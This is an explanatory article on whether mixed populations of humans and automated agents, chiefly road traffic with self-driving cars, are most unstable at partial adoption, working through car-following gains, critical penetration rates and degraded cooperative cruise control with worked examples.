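# Stability of mixed populations of humans and AI agents during partial adoption

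## What does it mean for a mixed population to be most fragile at partial adoption?

A mixed population is a system in which human actors and automated agents act side by side and affect one another. Examples include a motorway with some self-driving cars, a stock exchange where algorithms trade against people, and an online group with chatbots among its members. Automation usually spreads gradually, so these systems pass through a period in which some actors are machines and some are not. This period can be long. *Frequency-domain stability analysis of mixed traffic flow* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) predicts a "prolonged transitional stage" on the roads. Intermediate fragility is the claim that a system is less stable at some point in this period than it is with only humans or only machines.

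### A traffic jam with no obvious cause

Road traffic gives the plainest example. In 2008 the physicist Yuki Sugiyama of Nagoya University and colleagues put 22 cars on a circular track 230 metres round, with nothing on it to hold them up, and asked the drivers to go steadily at 30 km/h. According to the Institute of Physics's press release, *An accident?* (2008), traffic flowed freely at first, but then the effect of one driver changing speed travelled round the circle and briefly stopped cars. The jam took roughly ten minutes to appear, as Nakayama, Fukui and colleagues (2009) report in *Metastability in the formation of an experimental traffic jam*. This kind of jam is called a stop-and-go wave, a band of braking and accelerating cars that travels backwards through dense traffic.

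Traffic waves can form without a careless driver, because drivers constantly make small corrections to keep a comfortable gap, and in dense traffic these corrections build up from car to car. In *Control of multi-agent systems*, Piccoli (2023) simulated 22 cars on a ring, all using the same car-following model (a rule that sets a car's acceleration from its speed, its gap to the car ahead and the difference in speed between the two). Waves appeared there too, and persisted.

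If the wave comes from the way ordinary drivers respond to one another, replacing some of them may change it. The penetration rate, p, is the share of actors that are automated, from 0 (all human) to 1 (all automated). Replacing one driver on Sugiyama's ring raises p by about 0.045. *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles* (Stern, Cui and colleagues, 2017) showed that computer control of a single car's speed could damp the wave on a similar ring. The researchers designed that controller to smooth traffic, but most automated cars have other purposes, and adding more of them may weaken the wave at some values of p and strengthen it at others.

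### Four measures of fragility

A steady state is a pattern that would continue unchanged if nothing disturbed it. In the ring's steady state, every car has the same speed and the same gap in front. The state is stable if the system returns to it after a small disturbance, so one measure of fragility is whether small disturbances grow.

In *Phase transition in traffic jam experiment on a circuit*, Tadaki, Kikuchi and colleagues (2013) looked for the density at which traffic jams start to form. They ran 19 sessions with between 10 and 40 cars on a 314-metre indoor circuit in the Nagoya Dome. With 25 cars, fluctuations in density appeared and faded without causing a jam, but jams formed with 28 or more. The critical density is therefore between 0.08 and 0.09 cars per metre.

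With 28 to 30 cars, however, Tadaki and colleagues saw both free flow and jammed flow at the same density. Free flow in that range is metastable: it survives small disturbances, but a large enough one causes a jam. Someone who tested only small disturbances would conclude that the traffic was stable. The largest disturbance a system can absorb is therefore a separate measure of stability, and it can shrink while the system remains stable against small ones.

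Average performance, such as speed on a road or points or profits elsewhere, is also distinct from stability, and so is the variation of outcomes. In the Nagoya Dome experiment, average speed fell on both days as the number of cars rose, but the spread of speeds grew with the number of cars only on the second day. On the first day the drivers were extremely cautious, and crowding slowed them without making their speeds more uneven. A drop in the average is therefore poor evidence of instability. An average that looks good can also mislead. In two sessions where cars stopped or nearly stopped, the plot of flow against density resembled free flow because the counting points registered only moving cars.

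In financial markets the measures can even move in opposite directions, with calmer ordinary days but possibly more damage from a rare shock. High-frequency trading algorithms, which trade large volumes at great speed, regularly reduce short-term volatility, according to *Human-machine social systems* (Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues, 2024), a review later retitled *A new sociology of humans and machines*. But these algorithms can also set off cascades, because most of them react similarly to the same public information.

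The distinction matters when comparing fields because traffic theory mostly studies how small disturbances grow, whereas experiments on groups tend to report averages. A low average alone is not evidence of how a group would respond to a shock.

### Four shapes

Under any measure, fragility can change with p in several ways. It may fall steadily, with each added machine damping disturbances a little. Partial adoption is then better than none, and the only drawback is that the full benefit comes late.

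The system may also switch between unstable and stable at a threshold called the critical penetration rate. This apparent jump often reflects a steady fall in fragility. If the growth of disturbances weakens smoothly as p rises, it eventually turns into decay, and a yes-or-no test of stability changes its result at that point. In the traffic model of Han and colleagues, a line of cars is stable at every speed only once about 96% of them are automated.

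If a mixed population is most fragile at partial adoption, instability should peak at intermediate levels of adoption. The same model has a version of this peak, since the range of speeds at which traffic is unstable extends up to about 21 metres per second for p between 0.2 and 0.8. One model can produce either a threshold or a peak depending on which quantity is plotted, so a claim that fragility is greatest at partial adoption means little unless it specifies how fragility is measured.

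Finally, fragility may keep rising all the way to full adoption, because AI agents that act alike cause more trouble as their number grows. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) reports an experiment in which rooms of 20 players chose between two roads. In all-human rooms, people followed a tip recommending one road 51% of the time; in all-agent rooms, AI agents did so 3% of the time. If both kinds of player had kept those habits in mixed rooms, the share on the recommended road would have fallen short of one half by 0.11 with five agents, 0.23 with ten and 0.35 with fifteen. However, the people did not keep their habits in mixed rooms, which complicates the result.

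If fragility rises steadily with adoption, a planner might cap the number of machines. If it peaks at partial adoption, either continuing or reversing adoption would be better than stopping halfway.

### Why anyone would expect a peak

The intuition that a mixed population is most fragile at partial adoption comes from counting pairs of neighbours. If machines make up a share p of the population and are placed at random, a pair consists of two humans with probability (1 − p)², two machines with probability p², and one of each with probability 2p(1 − p), since either member can be the machine. Mixed pairs make up 18% of all pairs at p = 0.1 and 42% at p = 0.3, peak at 50% at p = 0.5, and fall back to 18% at p = 0.9. If friction arises where humans and machines meet, it is greatest when they are equally numerous.

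On a road, the order within a pair also matters, because a driver responds mainly to the car ahead. Han and colleagues model automated cars that receive data by radio from a connected car in front. Behind a human driver, who sends no data, such a car switches to a degraded mode, in which it relies on its own sensors and drives in a simpler way. Automated cars behind human drivers make up p(1 − p) of the traffic, a share that again peaks at p = 0.5, where it reaches a quarter. But the chance that any one automated car has a human in front is 1 − p, which is highest for the earliest adopters and falls as adoption grows.

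The arrangement of automated cars can matter as much as their share. On a ring of 22 cars, 11 of them automated, all 22 neighbouring pairs are mixed if automated cars alternate with human drivers, but only two are mixed if the automated cars travel in one block. Random placement makes about half the pairs mixed. Anything that separates the two kinds, such as a reserved lane, therefore weakens the argument for a peak at p = 0.5.

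The count is in any case only a reason to look, because mixed pairs might behave perfectly well. Some simple bookkeeping shows what has to hold. Let h, m and a stand for the trouble that comes from an average human-human, mixed and machine-machine pair, and suppose that trouble simply adds up. The average per pair is then

F(p) = (1 − p)²h + 2p(1 − p)m + p²a.

This curve has a peak strictly between 0 and 1 only if m is greater than both h and a, meaning that mixed pairs are worse than both human pairs and machine pairs. If m lies between h and a, F either rises or falls all the way from 0 to 1, however many mixed pairs there are at the halfway point.

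When a peak exists, it is at p = (m − h)/(2m − h − a), which equals one half only if the two pure populations are equally troublesome. When h = 1 and a = 0, for example, machines cause no trouble among themselves. With m = 2, the peak is then at p = 1/3 and is a third higher than the all-human level. With m = 1.2, it is at p = 1/7 and is only about 3% higher than the all-human level. Being most fragile at equal numbers is therefore a much stricter condition than being most fragile at some intermediate mix.

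The assumption of simple addition fails in real systems. On a road, each car multiplies the disturbance it receives, so one strongly damping car can cancel the amplification from several others. People also change their behaviour around machines, which makes h and m functions of p.

*Human-agent coordination in a group formation game* (Takko, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in which thirty players on a network swapped places with their neighbours to gather their own colour into one cluster. All-human groups reached the maximum score in all four of their games. Groups of 15 people and 15 software agents did worse than both the all-human groups and simulated groups made up entirely of agents. This is close to what we would expect if mixed pairs behave worse, but the evidence is thin. There were only 13 games, with 30 volunteers, and every mixed group was half agents,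 so the experiment cannot show which share of agents makes a group most fragile. The agents followed a rule that Takko and colleagues had fitted to an earlier, fully cooperative game, while the people now earned points partly for their own colour. The mixed groups therefore combined different aims as well as different kinds of player. Takko and colleagues also attribute the weakest results to contacts between agents, which is hard to reconcile with all-agent groups doing better.

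Other tasks give the opposite result. In *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (2026), groups that combined people with agents running on Google's Gemini 2.5 reached high-value solutions faster than groups of either kind alone. In the mixed groups, the agents' wording became more varied and people made more unique guesses. In the notation above, m is then smaller than both h and a, and partial adoption works best. Both experiments measured performance, so neither establishes how a mixed group would respond to a shock.

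### The question for AI systems in general

Researchers who write about AI systems as a whole have paid more attention to the three kinds of pair than to the midpoint of adoption. Tsvetkova and colleagues argue that collective outcomes "cannot be deduced from either human or machine behavior alone". Machines act differently from people, and people treat machines differently from other people. Merely suspecting that machines are present can change how people behave. Tsvetkova and colleagues advise engineers to design and train machines separately for dealing with humans and with other machines, and advise researchers to compare mixed networks with human-only and machine-only ones. They are cautious about the effect of the number of machines, writing that the benefits of algorithms in markets depend crucially on "the machines' prevalence", along with their speed and the quality of their information.

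Economists have posed the problem in nearly the same terms. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) lists as an open question how firms should organise teams when coordination costs differ for human-human, human-AI and AI-AI relationships. Agents might work better with other agents than with people, which would make m larger than a and meet half of the condition for a peak.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists feedback loops, cycles, chaos and phase transitions under the heading "Destabilising Dynamics". A phase transition is an abrupt change in a system's overall behaviour, and a small change, "such as the introduction of new agents", can be enough to cause one. This implies a threshold, which could lie at any level of adoption. The paper also expects more instability in systems with more fast-moving AI agents, which suggests that instability rises steadily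 with adoption. A footnote gives a reason to expect fragility early in adoption instead, because in some mathematical models, slow systems with a small number of fast elements can shift dramatically. However, it is not always clear how well such models fit complex real-world cases, as the paper acknowledges.

Gaps in testing could also cause problems that keep growing after adoption passes one half. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that organisations may build and evaluate agents on the assumption that they will deal with humans, while those agents may increasingly meet other agents, which could produce "untested emergent behaviours". Under random mixing, machine-machine pairs make up 1% of pairs at p = 0.1, 25% at p = 0.5 and 81% at p = 0.9. Early experience would therefore include very little of the machine-machine contact that later dominates. The "correlated errors"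 that Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026) warn of in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* would probably grow in a similar way if the machines share the same faults.

Researchers have only recently begun to study mixed populations between the two extremes. In *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups*, Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney (2026) treat human-only and AI-only networks as the boundary cases of one framework and focus on the mixtures between them. They also report that in groups of a single kind, diversity helps up to a point and then adds friction, so a modest mixture could improve on uniformity. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe intermediate fragility most directly. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, they write that when people and language-model agents try to settle on a shared description, "intermediate proportions disrupt convergence".

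Tsvetkova and colleagues left mixed traffic out of their review, saying that others had discussed it extensively. Mixed traffic is the setting where researchers can write down how each vehicle responds to the one in front and calculate how a whole line of vehicles will behave.

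## How does a disturbance grow or fade along a line of human and automated drivers?

A car-following model gives a car's acceleration as a function f(h, r, v), where h is the gap to the car ahead, r is the rate at which that gap is opening, and v is the car's own speed. A sensible driver accelerates harder when the gap is larger or opening faster, and less hard when the car is already going faster. Nearly all car-following models share these properties, according to *Stability of multi-population traffic flows* (Hayat, Piccoli and Xiang, 2023), whose theorems on mixed traffic are central to this section.

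### Three numbers that describe a driver

Suppose one car departs slightly from the steady state. Let y be the excess in its gap, u the excess in its speed and u₀ the excess in the speed of the car ahead. For small departures only the slopes of f matter, and the rule becomes

rate of change of u = αy − βu + γu₀.

Here α is the response to the gap, β the response to the car's own speed and γ the response to the leader's speed. All three are positive. β is larger than γ because it combines γ, the reaction to closing in on the leader, with the car's tendency to return to the speed that suits the current gap.

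A driver might have (α, β, γ) = (0.5, 1.0, 0.4), in units of metres and seconds. This driver accelerates at 0.5 m/s² in response to one extra metre of gap, brakes at 1.0 m/s² when going 1 m/s too fast, and accelerates at 0.4 m/s² when the leader goes 1 m/s faster.

Linearisation replaces a curved rule with its slopes. This makes the equations for the whole line of cars solvable, but the answers hold only for small disturbances.

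### The gain of one car

Now let the leader's speed swing gently up and down at frequency w, measured in radians per second, so that one full swing takes 2π/w seconds. The car behind settles into a swing of the same frequency, but of a different size and with a lag. Differentiating the linear rule once, and using the fact that the gap changes at the rate u₀ − u, gives

(α − w² + iβw) × follower's swing = (α + iγw) × leader's swing,

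where i, the square root of −1, keeps track of the lag. The ratio of the two sizes is the gain, the factor by which one car enlarges or shrinks a disturbance of a given frequency before passing it back. Its square is

g(w)² = (α² + γ²w²) / ((α − w²)² + β²w²).

A car never enlarges a disturbance if g(w) is at most 1 at every frequency. That requires the top of the fraction to be no larger than the bottom. After multiplying out, α² cancels, every remaining term contains w², and dividing by it leaves

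w² + β² − γ² − 2α ≥ 0.

The w² term can only help, so slow disturbances are the hardest to damp. The inequality holds at every frequency exactly when

Δ = β² − γ² − 2α ≥ 0.

If Δ is negative, the car enlarges disturbances with w below √(−Δ) and shrinks faster ones. A line of identical cars with negative Δ therefore amplifies slow waves. In *Stabilizing Traffic Flow via a Single Autonomous Vehicle* (2017), Cui, Seibold and colleagues started from this result and asked when one automated car could calm a ring of human drivers.

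For the driver above, Δ = 1.0 − 0.16 − 1.0 = −0.16, and the cut-off is w = 0.4. This driver enlarges any swing with a period longer than about 16 seconds. The gain is largest, at 1.012, when the period is about 22 seconds. An increase of 1.2% is too small for anyone in the car to notice, but twenty such drivers in a row enlarge the swing by 28%, and about 190 make it ten times as large.

### From one car to a long line

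Each car passes its swing to the next, so gains multiply along the line. A line of n cars, of which a share p are automated, multiplies a disturbance by g_H(w) once for every human and by g_A(w) once for every automated car. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and dividing by n gives the average log-gain per car:

L(p, w) = (1 − p) ln g_H(w) + p ln g_A(w).

If L is negative at some frequency, disturbances of that frequency fade along the line, and if it is positive they grow.

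*A Hybrid Vehicle Platoon for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2021) distinguishes strict string stability, which requires every vehicle to shrink the disturbance, from weaker "head-to-tail" stability, which compares only the last vehicle with the first. A line containing drivers like the one above can never meet the strict definition, but it can meet the weaker one if the automated cars reduce the disturbance by more than the human drivers amplify it. Researchers usually mean the weaker kind when they report that some share of automated cars stabilises traffic.

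Long lines and rings need slightly different treatment because a growing disturbance on an open road may move away from where it began, while on a ring it always comes back. Wilson and Ward (2010), in *Car-following models*, classify open-road instabilities by whether they move away and in which direction.

### One critical penetration rate

Hayat and colleagues used these gains to determine when a ring shared by two kinds of driver is stable. If Δ is zero or positive for both kinds, traffic is stable in any proportion. If Δ is positive for one kind and negative for the other, there is a single critical penetration rate for the positive kind. Above that rate, the ring is stable however many cars it holds. Below it, the ring becomes unstable once it holds enough cars. Drivers with Δ exactly zero cannot stabilize an unstable kind at any share, because they damp the slowest waves too little.

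The order of the cars does not affect these results, because a product does not depend on the order of its factors. Three lorries in a row stabilise a ring exactly as well as three spread evenly around it, which Hayat and colleagues expected readers to find surprising.

The critical rate follows from the average log-gain. Requiring L to be no greater than zero at a frequency where humans amplify means that

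p / (1 − p) ≥ ln g_H(w) / (−ln g_A(w)).

The right-hand side is the number of automated cars needed per human driver at that frequency. If K is its largest value over all frequencies, the critical penetration rate is K / (1 + K).

Small rings can be misleading because they can be stable even when their drivers amplify slow swings. A wave can sustain itself on a ring only if it returns to its starting point in step, so the lags of all the cars must add up to a whole number of cycles. At the cut-off frequency of 0.4, each driver in the example delays the swing by about 1/11.3 of a cycle. Slower swings, which these drivers amplify, lag by less per car and so need more cars to complete a cycle. A ring of 11 such drivers is therefore stable, but a ring of 12 with the same spacing is not.

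The same effect lowers the apparent threshold in mixed traffic. Hayat and colleagues simulated rings of 10 to 120 cars, all with 10.4 metres of road per car, for a mixture whose theoretical threshold is 88.1%. On small rings, a much lower share of automated cars was enough to calm the traffic, and the required share came close to the theoretical value only above about 40 cars. The best-known ring experiments used about 20 cars, so their success with a single controlled car does not establish how many such cars a motorway would need.

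### Two automated cars compared

Suppose the human drivers all have the coefficients (0.5, 1.0, 0.4), and consider two designs of automated car. A loose follower, with coefficients (0.1, 0.8, 0.5), responds weakly to its gap. A tight follower, with coefficients (0.5, 1.3, 0.5), responds to its gap as strongly as the humans do. Both designs are stable, but the tight follower looks better judged by Δ alone, which is 0.44 for the tight follower and 0.19 for the loose one.

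| Frequency w (period) | Gain, human | Gain, loose follower | Gain, tight follower | Loose followers needed | Tight followers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (63 s) | 1.003 | 0.928 | 0.991 | 3.9% | 25.3% |
| 0.2 (31 s) | 1.009 | 0.828 | 0.965 | 4.8% | 21.0% |
| 0.3 (21 s) | 1.012 | 0.751 | 0.923 | 4.0% | 13.0% |
| 0.4 (16 s) | 1.000 | 0.687 | 0.867 | 0% | 0% |

The last two columns give the share of cars that must be automated to cancel the humans' amplification at each frequency. Traffic is stable only if the share is high enough for every frequency. For loose followers, the required share peaks at 4.8% near w = 0.22, so one automated car can offset the amplification of 19 human drivers. For tight followers, the required share rises toward 26.7% as the frequency falls, which means one automated car for fewer than three human drivers.

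The reason is how cars respond to very slow disturbances. When w is small, the log-gain is approximately −Δw² / (2α²), so at a given w it depends only on Δ/α². That ratio is 19 for the loose follower, 1.76 for the tight one and −0.64 for the humans. A car that lets its gap stretch and shrink absorbs part of a slow change in its leader's speed, so less of the change reaches the car behind, whereas a car that restores its gap promptly has to copy the change almost exactly. Hayat and colleagues likewise conclude that vehicles meant to calm traffic should respond only weakly to the gap, except for safety.

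In one example, aggressive drivers are mildly unstable (Δ = −0.84) and the other drivers are strongly stable (Δ = 7.28), yet 88.1% of cars must be of the stable kind for disturbances to fade. The share is so high because the stable drivers respond eight times as strongly to the gap, and this ratio is squared in the calculation. That gives 64 × 0.84 / 7.28, or about 7.4 stable cars for every unstable one. About one aggressive driver in eight is therefore enough to destabilise traffic that would otherwise be very calm. In simulations with 500 cars, differences in speed kept growing when 80% of the cars were stable and died away at 88.2%.

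Loose following has drawbacks. After an isolated disturbance, the loose follower in the table takes about 6 seconds to correct most of the error in its gap, compared with 1.5 seconds for the tight one. In dense traffic, other drivers may also move into a gap that the follower lets widen.

The order of the cars does not affect stability, but it does matter to the people inside them. In a line of 190 humans and 10 loose followers, a penetration rate of 5%, a swing with a period of 22 seconds leaves the line at about 70% of its original size, whatever the order. If there is a loose follower after every 19 humans, the swing never exceeds about 1.3 times its original size. If all the humans come first, it grows tenfold before the automated cars reduce it, and by then it may be too large for the linear calculation to apply.

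### Why published thresholds differ so much

Published critical penetration rates range from almost zero to nearly 90%, and most of the differences come from assumptions about what the automated cars may do.

The critical rate is effectively zero in the case that Cui and colleagues studied, where a single automated car can stabilise any number of human drivers because there is no random noise and no limit on how strongly the automated car responds. Zheng, Wang and Li (2018), in *Smoothing Traffic Flow via Control of Autonomous Vehicles*, stabilised a simulated 400-metre ring in which one of the 20 cars was automated. By changing that car's target speed, they also raised the speed of the whole ring from 15 to 16 m/s. They tested a 5% share of automated cars, but simulations with one automated car do not necessarily measure the minimum share needed.

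The most frequently repeated figure for the share of automated cars needed to stabilise traffic is 6%. It comes from *Stabilizing traffic with autonomous vehicles* (2018), in which Wu, Bayen and Mehta searched for the controller that could stabilise the most human drivers while keeping the car's responses comfortable for passengers and its gap to the car ahead within set bounds after a disturbance. At all traffic densities, one car with the best controller could stabilise up to 16 human drivers, which makes one car in 17 automated. Fewer than 3% would be enough at some densities, but not at the most difficult ones.

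Wu and colleagues assumed that all human drivers are identical and react without delay. Their best controller also had α equal to zero, so it ignored its gap. They call this unreasonable, since such a car might behave unsafely in an emergency, and suggest imposing a minimum response to the gap. With that restriction, their search always returned the smallest response allowed, so the threshold depends heavily on the minimum a designer chooses.

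Two papers by MirSaleh Bahavarnia and Ahmad Taha of Vanderbilt University show how heavily the critical rate, the share of automated cars needed to stabilize traffic, depends on the limits placed on the automated car's coefficients. Both papers use human drivers with the coefficients (0.94, 1.5, 0.9). *How many autonomous vehicles are required to stabilize traffic flow?* (2024) lets each coefficient of the automated car lie anywhere between 0.01 and 2. The best car has (0.01, 2, 0.01), and one is enough for 184 human drivers, a critical rate of 0.54%. *Stabilizing Traffic Flow Via Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) requires each coefficient to be at least 0.8, and the same calculation gives 15.4%.

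Both calculations use identical human drivers, so this nearly thirtyfold difference comes entirely from the limits on the automated car. The 0.54% seems an unrealistic target for real roads, because a car with α = 0.01 and β = 2 needs about 200 seconds to correct most of an error in its gap, whereas one with α = 0.8 needs about 2 seconds. The 2024 paper acknowledges that a low threshold comes with this slow response.

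The length of the line and the variety of human drivers have smaller effects. The gain test is exact only for very long rings, so for a ring with 24 humans the 2026 paper instead checked directly that no wave on that ring grows. By this check, four automated cars (14.3% of all cars) were enough, compared with five under the gain test. When the human coefficients varied at random by up to 15%, five were needed (17.2%).

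With 12 slightly varied human drivers, the direct check required only one automated car for stability, while the gain test required three. Both rings were stable, but the one with a single automated car strayed 28% further from its steady state after a disturbance, and the smallest change in the cars' behaviour that could make it unstable was 92% smaller. A minimum of this kind leaves almost no margin for error, so a road authority would presumably want to stay well above it.

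Li, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Leveraging vehicle connectivity and autonomy to stabilize flow in mixed traffic conditions*, repeated the analysis of Wu and colleagues with delayed human reactions and drivers who differed from one another. One automated car could then stabilise fewer human drivers, which raises the requirement further. They made both changes at once, so their comparison does not separate the two effects. The kind of difference between drivers probably matters too, since *Stability of heterogeneous linear and nonlinear car-following models* (2024) finds that differences that scale a driver's responses affect stability differently from differences that add to them.

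Some thresholds are based on a different definition of p. *Nonlinear stability and critical penetration analysis of mixed autonomous traffic* (Lin, 2026) reports a threshold of about 17%, but every car in its model follows the same rule. Raising p makes each car look slightly further ahead and react slightly more to differences in speed. This gives a simple formula for the threshold, but Lin warns that it averages over the arrangement of the cars. The 17% describes a road where every driver is partly automated, so it is not directly comparable with the 6% from Wu and colleagues.

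### Why the middle cannot be the worst point if behaviour is fixed

In all these models, adding stable cars to unstable traffic helps stabilize it. The average log-gain implies a stronger result, which bears on the claim that mixed populations are most fragile at intermediate levels of adoption.

At any one frequency, L(p, w) is a straight line in p, running from the humans' log-gain at p = 0 to the automated cars' log-gain at p = 1. Let W(p) be the largest value of L over all frequencies, which measures how fast the most dangerous disturbance grows from car to car. Choose any mixture and find its most dangerous frequency. At that frequency the human log-gain is at most W(0), because W(0) is the humans' worst, and the automated log-gain is at most W(1). Therefore

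W(p) ≤ (1 − p)W(0) + pW(1).

In other words, W is a convex function, so it never rises above the straight line joining its ends. Each point on that line is a weighted average of the two end values and cannot exceed the larger one, so no mixture can be worse than the worse of the two pure populations. This holds for any gains, not just those given by the three-coefficient formula, as long as each type's gain stays the same as p changes.

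In the worked example, the line becomes less fragile from the first automated car onwards. With only human drivers, the worst disturbance grows by 1.24% per car. When 2.4% of the cars are loose followers, half the critical rate, it grows by 0.58% per car, slightly less than half as fast. At the critical rate of 4.8%, it stops growing.

Tracking neighbouring pairs can produce a peak because it lets a car's behaviour depend on its neighbour. The linear model with fixed behaviour has no separate term for a mixed pair, so a human driver has the same gain behind an automated car as behind another human.

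The result also applies to one speed at a time, because Hayat and colleagues hold the cruising speed fixed and let the length of the road adjust. On a road of fixed length, automated cars that keep longer or shorter gaps change everyone's speed, which also changes the human drivers' coefficients. Another measure of fragility is the range of speeds at which traffic is unstable. If humans were unstable only in slow traffic and automated cars only in fast traffic, a mixture might be unstable in both. The range could then be widest at intermediate adoption, even though disturbances did not grow fastest there at any given speed.

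Convexity does allow the middle to be better than both ends. Two unstable populations could form a stable mixture if they amplified different frequencies and each damped what the other enlarged. This cannot happen with the three-coefficient model, because every unstable type in it amplifies all frequencies from zero up to its cut-off, and two such types always overlap at the slow end. Delays make it possible. With a delay of τ seconds between sensing and acting, the formula of Li and colleagues changes the condition for damping to

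w² − 2βw sin(wτ) + β² − γ² − 2α cos(wτ) ≥ 0.

For very slow disturbances this is the old condition, but the sine term can make it fail at higher frequencies. With a delay of 0.8 seconds, for example, the tight follower still damps slow swings but amplifies those with periods between about 3.4 and 7.4 seconds, by a factor of up to 2.6. A road full of such cars would be far less stable than one full of the humans in the example. But those humans strongly damp quick swings and amplify only slow ones, so a mix of the two types is stable when the automated share is between about 27% and 52%, although neither type is stable alone.

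## When does theory make the middle of adoption the worst point?

A mixture cannot be more unstable than the worse of its two pure populations as long as each kind of car behaves the same way whatever is in front of it. Many automated cars do not meet this condition. Adaptive cruise control (ACC) keeps a set time gap to the car ahead using only the car's own sensors. Cooperative adaptive cruise control (CACC) also receives data by radio from the car ahead, so it can react sooner and follow more closely. Most human-driven cars have no such radio. A CACC car following one of them falls back on ACC, its degraded mode, and may then amplify waves that it would damp behind another automated car.

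*Influence of CAV Clustering Strategies on Mixed Traffic Flow Characteristics* (2020) cites a 2019 analysis in which cars with degraded cooperative adaptive cruise control (CACC) made mixed traffic less stable, given the technology of the time.

### Three kinds of follower

Suppose automated cars take random places in the line. A given car is automated with probability p, and so, independently, is the car ahead of it. The line then contains three kinds of follower:

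- CACC cars, with share p²
- ACC cars, with share p(1 − p)
- human drivers, with share 1 − p

Han and colleagues built their stability test on these shares. They raise the gain of each kind of follower to the power of its share, multiply the results, and call the traffic stable if the product is at most 1 at every frequency. In logarithms, the average log-gain per car is

L(p, w) = p² ln g_C(w) + p(1 − p) ln g_A(w) + (1 − p) ln g_H(w),

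where C, A and H stand for CACC, ACC and human. With fixed behaviour, L was a straight line in p at each frequency. Here it is a curve, and a curve can rise above both of its ends.

Whether theory makes the middle of adoption the worst point depends on the cars. Han and colleagues took their rules for CACC (with a time gap of 0.6 seconds) and ACC (1.5 seconds) from earlier experiments with real vehicles. The responses to the gap, the car's own speed and the leader's speed, written (α, β, γ), are roughly (2.81, 3.25, 1.56) for the CACC car and (0.23, 0.415, 0.07) for the ACC car. That gives Δ = 2.5 for CACC, which damps waves at all frequencies, and Δ = −0.29 for ACC, which amplifies any swing with a period longer than about 12 seconds. The ACC car's weak point is its low γ. It hardly responds to a change in its leader's speed until the gap has changed, and then it has to overcorrect. It enlarges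 a swing with a period near 16 seconds by 29%.

How strongly a car damps very slow disturbances depends on Δ/(2α²), which can be called its index. A line of cars damps slow disturbances if the weighted average of the indices,

S(p) = p²C + p(1 − p)A + (1 − p)H,

is positive, and amplifies them if it is negative. The parameters above give C ≈ 0.16 and A ≈ −2.77. CACC scores low because it is a tight follower. One degraded car therefore cancels the damping of about 17 cooperating ones.

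### A road that is stable only at the ends

Suppose human drivers are slightly stable, with H = 0.10, a value chosen only for illustration.

| Automated share p | CACC | ACC (degraded) | Human | S(p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.10 |
| 10% | 1% | 9% | 90% | −0.16 |
| 30% | 9% | 21% | 70% | −0.50 |
| 50% | 25% | 25% | 50% | −0.60 |
| 70% | 49% | 21% | 30% | −0.47 |
| 90% | 81% | 9% | 10% | −0.11 |
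| 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.16 |

Traffic is stable when all cars are driven by humans or all are automated, but it is unstable when the automated share is between about 4% and 94%, and S is lowest at 49%. Automated cars that drive badly behind humans are enough to produce this full form of intermediate fragility.

How badly? The last term of S can be split, since H(1 − p) equals H(1 − p)² + Hp(1 − p). Then

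S(p) = (1 − p)²H + p(1 − p)(A + H) + p²C.

This has the same form as the count of neighbouring pairs, with H for two humans, C for two machines and (A + H)/2 for a mixed pair. The mixed value is an average because in half the mixed pairs a human follows a machine and behaves as usual, which gives H, and in the other half a machine follows a human and runs in degraded mode, which gives A.

At p = 0 the slope of S is A − H. Stability therefore falls at first exactly when A is below H, that is, when a degraded automated car is worse than the human driver it replaces. The quality of CACC has no bearing on this, because at the start there are practically no automated cars with another one in front. CACC matters later on. S turns upward again before full adoption only if C is greater than the average of A and H. When both conditions hold, the lowest point is at

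p = (H − A) / (2(C − A)),

which is one half only if H = C. The example comes close to one half because 0.10 and 0.16 are nearly equal beside −2.77.

A dip in S does not always mean instability. If H and C are both positive, S falls below zero somewhere in the middle only when A is less than −(H + 2√(HC)), which is about −0.35 in the example. If the degraded mode were only mildly unstable, this road would remain stable at every level of adoption.

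The dip disappears if the model leaves out degradation. If CACC cars cooperated no matter what vehicle was ahead, S would be pC + (1 − p)H, a straight line in p. Earlier analyses that made this assumption therefore found that unstable human traffic became steadily more stable as the share of CACC cars rose.

### Does the published model have a real peak?

Han and colleagues describe human drivers with the intelligent driver model, a standard car-following model, using a desired time gap of 1.6 seconds. They report that traffic becomes stable at every speed once about 87.3% of cars are automated, if CACC cars always keep their data. With degradation, the required share rises to about 96.0%. If radio contact between automated cars also fails 5% of the time, it rises to 99.7%, and at a failure rate of 5.75% no share is enough. This is because, by the index, the degraded cars on a fully automated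 road cancel all the damping from the others once the failure rate reaches 5.4%.

These results concern the end of adoption. The evidence for a peak in the middle is a map of speed against penetration rate p, on which the unstable region extends up to about 21 m/s for p between 0.2 and 0.8. This does not show a peak, because all-human traffic is already unstable over most of that speed range. Putting the published parameters into the paper's formulas gives instability for human drivers alone from about 1 m/s to just over 21 m/s. One passage of the paper describes human traffic as stable at low speeds and unstable at high ones, which is roughly the reverse of what its equations give.

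There are only two narrow ranges of speed where both pure populations are stable but some mixtures are unstable. One is between about 21.3 and 22.4 m/s. At 22 m/s, H is about 1.0 and the index is negative for p between 39% and 91%. The instability there is too weak to matter much. At p = 0.65, the worst disturbance grows by little more than 0.01% per car, so a line of a thousand cars would enlarge it by about 14%. The other range is below about 1 m/s. The instability is stronger there, and at 0.5 m/s an even mixture enlarges the worst disturbance by about 4% per car, but traffic at that speed has nearly stopped.

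At ordinary speeds between these two ranges, the growth rate of disturbances does have a substantial peak, but the map shows only whether they grow. At 10 m/s, with the same parameters and the full gain formula, the worst growth rate is 1.9% per car with only human drivers. It rises to 3.0% when about 45% of cars are automated and stays above the all-human rate until the automated share reaches about 75%. A line of 40 cars would roughly double the worst disturbance in all-human traffic and more than triple it near the peak. At 15 m/s the pattern is similar but weaker, with a rise from 1.3% to about 1.8%. By a similar test, the first automated cars make matters worse if a degraded car amplifies disturbances more than a human does at the frequency that human drivers amplify most.

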